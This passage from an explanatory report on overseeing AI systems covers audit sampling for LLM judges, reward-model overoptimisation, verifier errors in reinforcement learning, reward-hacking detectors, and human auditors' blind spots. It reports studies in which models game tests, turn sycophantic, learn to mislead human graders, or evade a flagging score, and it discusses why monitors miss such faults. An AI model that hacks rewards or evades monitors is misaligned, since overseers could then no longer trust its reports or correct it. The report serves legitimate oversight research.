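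These results are consistent with the theory of Angelopoulos and colleagues, in which targeting audits is no better than auditing at a fixed rate if the score is equally unreliable everywhere. Targeting helps only if the overseer can tell where the score is less reliable. The company can, because the expected squared error is 57 times as large for a flagged transcript as for an unflagged one. An overseer who has only a judge's stated confidence should first check in past audits whether low confidence goes with more errors.

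### Letting a confident judge decide alone

Sometimes an overseer needs a verdict on every output and wants to know which of the judge's verdicts can stand without an audit. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, accept a verdict only if the judge's confidence exceeds a threshold, and set the threshold so that a chosen share of the accepted verdicts will match human ones. Their judges compare two answers, and the human label is the annotators' majority preference. The procedure has four steps:

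1. Collect a calibration set of outputs with both human labels and judge verdicts.
2. Start with a very strict threshold and count how many of the accepted verdicts are wrong.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. With a 10% risk of being misled, this is the rate at which so few errors would turn up only 10% of the time.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop at the last point where the plausible error rate is still within the target.

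Suppose the target is at most 10% errors and a threshold accepts 200 verdicts in the calibration set. The threshold passes only if at most 14 of the verdicts are wrong, even though 10% of 200 is 20. The guarantee needs this margin because even 15 errors could too easily come from a judge whose true error rate is above 10%.

Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, with 500 calibration examples and 1,000 random splits of the data. When a judge wasn't confident enough, the comparison went to a stronger model, and if the strongest model wasn't confident either, the system gave no verdict. No comparisons went to a person, though an overseer could send the undecided ones to experts. The system decided 55.7% of the comparisons and met the 90% agreement target in 90.8% of the splits, as promised. A rule that accepted GPT-4's verdict whenever the model's own confidence was 90%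 or higher decided 89.6% of the comparisons but met the target in only 42% of the splits.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a more lenient rule. With a 10% target, each correct accepted verdict in the calibration set adds 0.1 points and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The overseer picks the loosest threshold with a total of at least 1 point. A threshold that accepts 200 verdicts can pass with 19 errors instead of 14, so the judge usually decides more cases.

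SCOPE is more lenient because it guarantees the target error rate only on average over the calibration sets an overseer might draw, whereas Jung and colleagues guarantee it for at least 90% of those sets. In tests with a 10% target, SCOPE's average error rate was 9.7% to 9.9%, so the rate presumably exceeded 10% in many individual runs. An overseer who calibrates once and then relies on the threshold for months should prefer Jung and colleagues' stricter rule.

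As stated, either promise would be almost useless to the company, because both limit the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. If the company accepted the verdict "good" for every unflagged transcript, only 0.2% of those verdicts would be wrong, which meets almost any target, but 200 of the month's 1,000 faults would be missed. A useful promise would limit the share of faulty transcripts that go unread. To be 90% confident that this share is below 10%, the company would need at least 22 known faults in its calibration set and a score that flagged all of them. At a fault rate of 1%, finding that many would take about 2,200 random audits.

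### Why the promise lapses, and why some unflagged outputs always need an audit

Both guarantees assume that the new outputs and the calibration set are like random draws from the same pool. This assumption fails when developers release a new version of an agent, users bring different tasks, or developers train a model to raise the judge's score.

Suppose a judge's accepted verdicts are wrong on 4% of routine tasks and 24% of unusual ones. If 20% of the accepted verdicts concern unusual tasks, the error rate is 8%, within a 10% target. If that share rises to 50%, the error rate becomes 14%. The threshold and the judge's reported confidence stay the same, and experts don't see the extra errors because they don't audit accepted verdicts. Random audits of 200 accepted verdicts a month would find about 28 errors instead of 16, enough to show that the old calibration no longer holds.

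Experts should audit a random sample of accepted outputs rather than those with the lowest confidence, because classifiers make many errors with high confidence. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors. For classifiers trained on labels from two language models, the ranges were 11% to 30% for one model and 21% to 39% for the other. Reviewers who read only low-confidence cases would miss all of these errors, and would miss more with the classifiers trained on model labels, even where those classifiers made fewer errors overall.

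An overseer who wants to target most audits can still give every output a minimum chance of being audited. The error-predicting method that Baumann and colleagues tested spreads 10% of the sampling evenly over all the texts. At the company, that would mean spreading 100 audits over 100,000 transcripts, which gives each at least a 0.1% chance of an audit. Without such a minimum, a transcript that looks perfectly safe under a graded score might have a 1 in 100,000 chance. If an expert audited it and found a fault, that fault would count as 100,000 and raise the estimated fault rate by 100 percentage points. With the minimum, it would add at most one point. That is still as large as the true fault rate, so a company that mainly wants a stable estimate should reserve more than 10% of its audits for random sampling.

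## What happens to a score when a model is trained to raise it?

A score's error rates can change once a developer uses it to choose among outputs or as the reward in training. An output can score highly because it is good or because the score overrates it, and selecting for high scores favours both kinds. If selection continues long enough, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

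Suppose a score ranks a model's answers perfectly by quality, except that one answer in 1,000 gets the top score despite being only average. A developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. In the table, quality follows a bell curve and is measured in standard deviations above the average answer.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the chosen answer is one that fools the score | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
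|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0 |

A random audit of 300 answers would miss this flaw 74% of the time, and the score would look almost perfect. The flaw has little effect until the developer selects for high scores strongly enough to pick out the answers it affects.

### How quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels. They then optimized for a proxy's score, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

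They plotted the gold score against the distance between the new policy and the original one. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence. For each output of the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one, and average the results. For best-of-n sampling this comes to ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gains in gold score followed

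$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here α reflects how much early optimisation helps, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both constants differ between the two methods. With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

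The constants changed smoothly with proxy size, and larger proxies led to higher gold scores. Policy size mattered little, though *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. In a summary post of the same name, they add that penalizing KL divergence during training did not raise the gold score reached at any given distance. So in their setting, the penalty achieved no more than stopping early would.

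Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, calls it "remarkably consistent across different alignment methods and model sizes". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, but a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weak. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

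Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a developer has M comparisons and keeps the KL divergence below K, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards among answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and they carry no information about any others. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws from a bell curve, and that maximum grows very slowly. If p is 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the limit by only about 8%.

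In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters again stood in for human judges, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The square-root-of-a-logarithm rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It suggests increasing K only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula puts an upper limit on the possible gain but doesn't predict how far quality falls when a developer raises K beyond that level.

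*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that the square-root relation between gain and K is only an upper limit. For a policy trained to the optimum with a KL penalty of weight λ, it derives an exact gain of λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. It also proves that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking. The two papers differ on how gain rises with K, but in both papers a proxy with errors can mislead a developer who optimises it too hard.

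It is also hard for a developer to find a score that can't rise while quality falls. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem by Skalse and others. Roughly, unless a score is trivial or ranks all possible policies in the same order as true quality does, some policy has a higher average score but lower quality than another. Training may never reach such a pair, so the direction in which it moves the policy also matters.

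### When accepted errors take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study what happens when a model is trained against a verifier that gives each output a reward of 1 or 0, in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct output, so each output is either correct, an accepted error or a rejected error. Let p be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted outputs that are errors. The average reward is p, whatever q is, and the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q).

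Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 80% during training, while the share of errors among accepted outputs doubles from 20% to 40%. Outputs that are both accepted and correct still rise from 40% to 48% of the total. If acceptance rises only to 60%, they fall to 36%, even though the reward has gone up. In general, their share falls when the loss from more errors among accepted outputs outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

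To work out when q grows, Moya and colleagues consider the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would most increase the logarithm of each group's probability. Call these directions s_G for correct outputs, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected outputs. As long as all three groups occur, the share of accepted errors grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0.$$

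The first term is positive if changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. For example, learning the answer format that a verifier expects might help careless answers more than careful ones. If the term is negative, learning the task tends to make accepted errors rarer relative to correct outputs.

The second term is never negative, and it increases with q if the directions stay the same. Accepted errors also earn reward, so the more common they are, the more they influence the next update. The same error may therefore die out if it is rare at the start but take over if it is more common.

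The simplest case has one prompt, one output of each kind and a separate parameter for each output. In this case, the share of accepted errors grows if they are more common than correct outputs and shrinks if they are less common. In a real network, the outputs share parameters, so the tipping point can be different and change during training.

In simulations of a slightly more complex problem, the outcome again depended on the starting point. When 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout the recorded training.

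Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only part of each answer, and every prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct outputs, 30% wrong outputs that the verifier accepted, and 40% outputs that it rejected. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows that a model can pass nearly every check while getting almost all answers wrong, but not how often real training goes wrong, because the researchers built the failure into the task.

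### Why the training record can't settle the matter

A developer in this position has a detailed record of prompts, outputs, verdicts and parameter changes. Moya and colleagues prove that no method can reliably detect accepted errors from this record alone:

1. Imagine two worlds with the same prompts, verifier, initial model, training procedure and random draws. In the first, every accepted output is correct. In the second, some accepted outputs are wrong.
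2. At the first training step, the model produces the same output in both worlds, and the verifier gives the same verdict. The training procedure therefore changes the model in the same way.
3. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two records are identical however long training lasts.
4. A monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither. It either gives a false alarm in the first world or misses the errors in the second.

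If the monitor makes random choices, its detection rate in the second world equals its false alarm rate in the first. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help.

Even a developer who knows that some accepted outputs are wrong can't tell from the record which ones. If those outputs were correct and the other accepted outputs were wrong, the record would be the same. Any guess about whether a particular accepted output is correct would therefore be right in one case and wrong in the other.

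Because of the same swap, a change to training that makes accepted errors rarer in one world makes correct outputs rarer in the other. No correction based only on the record can therefore guarantee both fewer accepted errors and no loss of correct outputs.

A KL penalty discourages a model from moving far from its original policy. If the divergence from that policy is K, the share of outputs that are accepted errors can't have changed by more than √(K/2), which is 10 percentage points when K is 0.02. This limit applies to decreases as well as increases, so the penalty also restricts how much training can reduce these errors.

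The proof assumes that any subset of the accepted outputs could be the correct ones. In practice, people usually know something about the task. Anyone who knows the rules of the digit task can see that the model's answers in the record are wrong, but that knowledge has to come from outside the record. A monitor may also happen to be right in a particular case, since the proof only rules out a guarantee that it will be right in every case.

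The other assumptions, such as a fixed verifier and a fixed set of prompts, matter less for this result. Allowing the verifier to reject some correct outputs only adds possible worlds, so it doesn't help the monitor. The condition for accepted errors to grow is less robust, because it assumes training in infinitely small, exact steps, which real training only approximates.

Audits can supply the information that the record lacks, though several recent detectors appear to work without them.

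### A detector that reads the reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a classifier, the Auditor, against a language model, the Hacker. The Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model while evading the Auditor. The Auditor learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activity. The researchers then train a new policy, reducing the reward for each answer the Auditor flags as suspect.

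The Auditor was tested on 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores from the reward model. The reward model's average score was 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's average estimated probability that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits.

Using the Auditor in training also reduced reward hacking. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

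| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward adjusted by the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving up correct answers when a user disagrees) | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Coding answers that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved at the first attempt | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

GPT-4 judged which coding answers counted as gaming, so that row includes its mistakes. The Auditor's reported accuracy is also inconsistent. In one test, it misclassified between 4% and 9% of good answers and exploits. In another, it rated the exploit as more suspect than the good answer in 82% of random pairs on average. The error rates in the first test would imply at least 85%. The first test probably used easier cases.

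This result doesn't contradict the proof. The reward model's internal activity adds no information by itself, because it would be the same in both imagined worlds. The outside information comes from human preferences between answers. The researchers checked the preferred answers against separate measurements of quality, and the Auditor then learned from those answers what good ones look like.

The Auditor's training also transferred poorly to a different kind of exploit. An Auditor trained on sycophancy ranked coding exploits correctly in 58% of pairs, and one trained on length did so in 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss exploits caused by flaws in the preference data. If annotators preferred confident wrong answers, an Auditor trained on their choices could learn to accept those answers.

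### A detector that reads training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a model to grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. To make reward hacking measurable, they added a bonus to the grade whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They used the grade without the bonus as the measure of quality, so the reference again came from a model. Five of the researchers also checked when the behaviour became visible, without knowing the reference dates.

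The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight training runs, beginning after 68 to 478 training steps. Exploitation tended to begin sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, presumably because ordinary training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers. On a set of medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

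The researchers then gave the logs of the six runs to a language-model agent, which could read the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and searched for the step at which the change began. The best version found reward hacking in every run, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average and 82 at worst. Two simpler monitors that judged each step on its own missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

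The agent's finding is consistent with the proof because the agent had more than the training logs. It also had the rubrics and a language model's general knowledge of what a good answer contains. The logs can show that self-praise became more common as scores rose, but concluding that the scores were undeserved also requires knowing that self-praise doesn't make medical advice better.

All six runs in the comparison contained reward hacking, so the test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. An agent that always reported hacking would also have been right six times. The accurate dates are better evidence because they show that the agent noticed a real change. However, the researchers chose biases that are easy to describe, and a factual error in fluent medical advice would be much less visible in the logs.

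### A detector trained on what robots did

*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward model that rates robot actions. A video model generates a video of the predicted result of a sequence of movements, and the reward model scores the video. The researchers used the scores to replace existing training examples with better ones.

In 384 test situations, the highest-scoring of five candidates replaced the existing example 310 times. In 219 of those cases (71%), the replacement was worse when the robot carried it out in a simulator. Average quality still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the good replacements gained more than the bad ones lost.

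Kong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise when the reward model was likely to overrate a candidate. Of the 310 replacements, 23 had been severely overrated. When one candidate in a random pair was overrated and the other wasn't, the classifier gave the overrated one a higher risk 77% of the time. When the researchers rejected risky candidates and those with only a small predicted advantage, 111 replacements remained, of which 59 (53%) were worse than the original. Average quality stayed at 0.460.

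Robots trained on the selected examples succeeded in 76.25% of trials, compared with 73.25% for the original examples and 74.78% for examples selected without the classifier. The classifier therefore added about 1.5 percentage points, averaged over three training runs. In a small test with recordings of a real robot, the full method raised the number of clean successes among 60 selected attempts from 35 to 42.

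Here the outside information is a dataset that pairs 32,000 imagined videos with the measured outcomes when a simulated robot made the same movements. The classifier also had an easier task than a monitor in reinforcement learning, where training against the monitor can teach a model to evade it. The researchers used the classifier once, to choose examples, and never trained the robot to get past it.

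### When the flag rate falls

Suppose the company that produces 100,000 transcripts a month starts training its agents with a penalty for every flagged transcript. A few months later, the share of flagged transcripts has dropped from 5.75% to 5.15%. The company wants to know whether its agents make fewer mistakes or have learned to make mistakes that the score misses.

If the fault rate is still 1% but the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 20%, the score flags 200 faulty transcripts and 4,950 good ones, for a total of 5,150. If the detection rate is still 80% but the fault rate has fallen to 0.2%, it flags 160 faulty transcripts and 4,990 good ones, which is also 5,150. A company that corrected the flag rate using its old error rates would calculate a fault rate of 0.2% in both cases and report that it had eliminated four-fifths of its faults.

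| | Before training | Agents make fewer faults | Agents evade the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty transcripts a month | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Share of transcripts flagged | 5.75% | 5.15% | 5.15% |
| Faults found in 1,000 audits of flagged transcripts | 139 | 31 | 39 |
| Faults found in 1,000 random audits of unflagged transcripts | 2 | 0.4 | 8 |

The flag rate changes only slightly despite a large change in the agents because most flags are false alarms. Even if the score detected no faults, it would still flag 4.95% of transcripts.

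Audits of flagged transcripts don't reliably distinguish evasion from real improvement either. With evasion, experts would find 39 faults instead of 139, which also looks like progress. They would find about 31 if the agents had really improved, and a difference of 8 could easily be chance.

The company can distinguish evasion from improvement much more clearly by auditing unflagged transcripts. Experts who audit 1,000 of them at random would find about 8 faults if the agents evade the score, and most likely none if the agents have improved. If the company treats three or more faults as a sign of evasion, it has about a 1% chance of being wrong in either case, provided that its experts recognise the faults they read. Auditing 685 unflagged transcripts, as in the division of audits that best estimates the fault rate, would still find an average of about 6 faults if the agents evade the score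 and 0.3 if they have improved.

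## What do human auditors miss, and is it what the score misses too?

Audits of unflagged transcripts reveal evasion only if the experts recognise the faults they read. Until now the audit label has counted as the truth, but experts overlook some faults and report others that aren't there. They may also overlook the faults that the score misses. Suppose the company's experts overlook three in four of these. A thousand audits of unflagged transcripts would then turn up about 2 faults instead of 8, and a company that treats three or more as a sign of evasion would miss the evasion about 65% of the time.

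Auditors' false alarms can distort the estimated fault rate more than their misses do. If 1% of transcripts are faulty and experts wrongly reject 1% of the good ones, 1,000 random audits will produce about 10 false alarms as well as the 10 real faults, and the estimated fault rate will double to 2%. The weighted correction can't remove this error.

### How accurate people are on hard outputs

There is little direct evidence on how many known faults experts catch, though the flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified had all got past an earlier review by expert engineers.

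Most studies where the correct answers are known rely on students or people hired online. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 experienced readers to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, and 10 engineering students to judge programs. The readers had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate.

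Two related projects covered a wider range of tasks. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited over 420 people to work on questions about knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) recruited 416 people and focused on tasks that resemble safety work.

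| Study | Task | Correct verdicts, one person | Correct verdicts, group vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Choosing between two answers about a passage | 57% to 59% | not reported |
| Wen and colleagues | Deciding whether a program is correct | 69% | not reported |
| Jain and colleagues | Checking a factual sentence | 75% | 81% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight mixed sets of questions | 44% | 50% |
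| Shi and colleagues | Eight safety-related sets of questions | not reported | 63% |

The figures from Wen and colleagues are for outputs from models before reinforcement learning. All the rows describe people working without AI help, and none describes specialists with as much time as they wanted. In the last two studies, the researchers deliberately chose material that would be difficult for people, models or both.

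Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. In the study by Shi and colleagues, groups of three caught 89.7% of unsafe plans for robots when the plans were written out in detail. Both projects also used SHADE-Arena, a set of long transcripts in which some AI agents carry out hidden sabotage. Of these tasks, it is the closest to the company's audits. Group votes on whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious were right for 42% of these transcripts in one project and 61% in the other. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

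People were also inconsistent. When two of the engineering students judged the same program, their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The label on a hard output therefore depends partly on who audited it.

### Do models learn to convince the people who grade them?

Wen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained small, 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate the students, who had been relying on about two simple tests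 of their own per program.

Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| | Reading, reward from similar verdicts | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs, reward from two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

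Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

These figures became the usual evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but they are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After fixing the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But the size of the effect in ordinary training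 is unknown, and the 18 to 24 point increases in the table shouldn't be used to estimate it.

Bugs in the training should not affect the mistakes evaluators made before it. With a few minutes per output, evaluators accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs, even though no model had been rewarded for persuading them.

### Should auditors see the score?

An auditor who knows why the score flagged a transcript can go straight to the suspicious step, but may also accept the score's verdict without enough checking. Psychologists described this tendency, called automation bias, in the 1990s in studies of aircraft cockpits, where people followed automated recommendations that contradicted their own correct judgement.

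Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's output help a human checker and which mislead them. Their AI fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or lower, where human help was most valuable because the AI was right only 60.5% of the time.

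Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of this output. The table lists most of the conditions. "No clear change" means the difference from working alone was not statistically significant.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
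| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| The verdict alone | better | no clear change |
| The verdict and the AI's confidence | better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | worse |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | no clear change | no clear change |

Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. It was also the only kind that clearly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. Because nine kinds were compared against the same baseline, one result this strong (p = 0.023) could still be luck. But the effect is plausible, because a quotation from a web page can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

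The researchers then combined the two sources, using the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and a majority vote of people otherwise. The combined method was right on 89.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Its accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people could see quoted evidence.

Part of that last gain probably came from practice, because the people who saw the evidence took part later and many of them could have done the task before. In a third round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first, and the combination with unaided people reached 90.3%. In that round, evidence no longer helped, and showing the verdict with everything else made people significantly less accurate. A display that helps new auditors may no longer help them a few months later.

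Xu and colleagues showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with an explanation. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right, but only by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and that smaller gain could be chance. The suggestions therefore gave people little help in correcting the model's mistakes. The paper calls this overreliance, although people's accuracy didn't fall on the questions the model got wrong.

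Shi and colleagues found an actual loss. They tried two kinds of help, with three raters per question in each condition:

- Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without its confidence.
- Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the divided questions. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong on its own, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's list, and on those Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's method. Judged only by overall accuracy, the help would have seemed harmless. On the detailed robot plans, the share of unsafe plans that people missed rose from 10.3% to 18.8% with the list and 15.1% with the divided questions.

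Giving people a list of alternative answers didn't protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. In one set of questions about lying models, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11% of those who chose from the list picked the right one. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so they may have found the same wrong answer convincing for the same reasons.

These were separate groups of volunteers, and the records don't show that people were assigned at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The number of votes also affects the comparison, because larger groups vote more accurately. In an early version of the data, one set had about seven votes per question without help and three with it, which made unaided people look better. Shi and colleagues removed the extra votes before calculating these results.

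An obvious remedy, which none of these studies tested, is to have the auditor read the transcript and record a verdict before seeing the score, with the option to revise it afterward. Jain and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which requiring a decision before showing the AI's advice reduced overreliance, and Shi and colleagues recommend trying this for oversight. It takes longer, and an auditor reading a long transcript unaided may miss the one step the score would have flagged.

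The case for a blind verdict is stronger when audits are used to estimate the fault rate, because experts who see the score's flags may repeat its errors. Suppose the company's experts audit 1,000 random transcripts with the flags visible. The sample contains 8 flagged faults, 2 unflagged faults and 50 false alarms. If the experts accept a fifth of the false alarms as faults and overlook one of the unflagged faults, they report 19 faults instead of 10. The estimated fault rate almost doubles, and the score appears to catch 18 of 19 faults, or 95%, when it really catches 8 of 10, or 80%.

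The company could therefore hide the flags in its random audits and keep the first verdict as the audit label. When experts are only looking for faults, it could show them the relevant passages of the transcript without the score's verdict.

### When the score and the auditor miss the same faults

An expert can make up for the score's weaknesses only by catching different faults. Let m_s be the share of faults that the score misses, m_a the share that the auditor misses, and ρ the correlation between the two kinds of miss. If both check every output, the share that gets past both is

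$$m_s m_a + \rho\sqrt{m_s(1-m_s)\,m_a(1-m_a)}.$$

The first term is the share of faults both would miss if their misses were independent. The second is the covariance of the misses, which Shi and colleagues call the excess joint error. If the score and the auditor each miss 20% of faults, the first term is 4% and the second is 16% times the correlation ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12% of faults, three times as many as if their misses were independent.

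How the score and the audit are arranged matters as much as how correlated their misses are. If the auditor sees only flagged outputs, a fault is found only when the score flags it and the auditor recognises it. If each check catches 80% of the faults it sees and their misses are independent, 64% of faults are found and 36% are missed.

| Correlation of misses | Missed if both check everything | Missed if the auditor sees only flagged outputs | Score's apparent detection rate |
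|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 36% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 32% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 24% | 95% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Correlation reduces the misses in the third column because the auditor then recognises more of what the score flags. With a correlation of 0.5, the auditor recognises 90% of the flagged faults but only 40% of the unflagged ones. Experts who mostly audit flagged work would seem very reliable, but they would be much less reliable on unflagged transcripts, where the company depends on them to find what the score missed.

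The last column shows the detection rate that the company would calculate for its score if it treated the audit labels as the truth, assuming the auditors raise no false alarms. This rate is correct when the misses are independent, even though the auditors overlook a fifth of the faults, because they overlook flagged and unflagged faults equally often. When the misses are correlated, the auditors also tend to overlook the faults that the score misses, so the calculated rate is too high, and it would be 100% if both always missed the same faults.

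To find out whether auditors and the score miss the same faults, the company needs faults that it knows about some other way, such as from planted test cases, customers' complaints or a much more thorough audit of a few transcripts. Comparing scores with audit labels can't show this, because when both miss a fault, the transcript gets a good score and a good label.

#### How much real errors overlap

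Shi and colleagues measured how much people's errors overlap with those of models. Groups of unaided people and Claude Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions. Given how often each was wrong, that figure would have been about 13% if their errors were independent. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's.

These correlations cover all right and wrong answers, not only missed faults, so they can't be used directly in the table. They do suggest that a person adds more to one model's verdict than another model does. If someone could always pick the right answer when either source gave it, a person and a model together would be right on 78% to 79% of the test questions, and the two models together on 75%.

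When the auditor is a stronger model and not a person, as in the Chatbot Arena test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, it can be more accurate than the scoring model and still add little if it makes the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that similarity between models weakens oversight, and its tests include a comparison of Gemma 2 27B, acting as a judge, with 38 other models.

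People's mistakes also overlap with each other's. In the first round by Jain and colleagues, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and each sentence had 5.5 verdicts on average. If five such people made independent mistakes on equally difficult sentences, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual figure was 80.6%, presumably because some sentences were hard for nearly everyone. Adding more auditors of the same kind would therefore help less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

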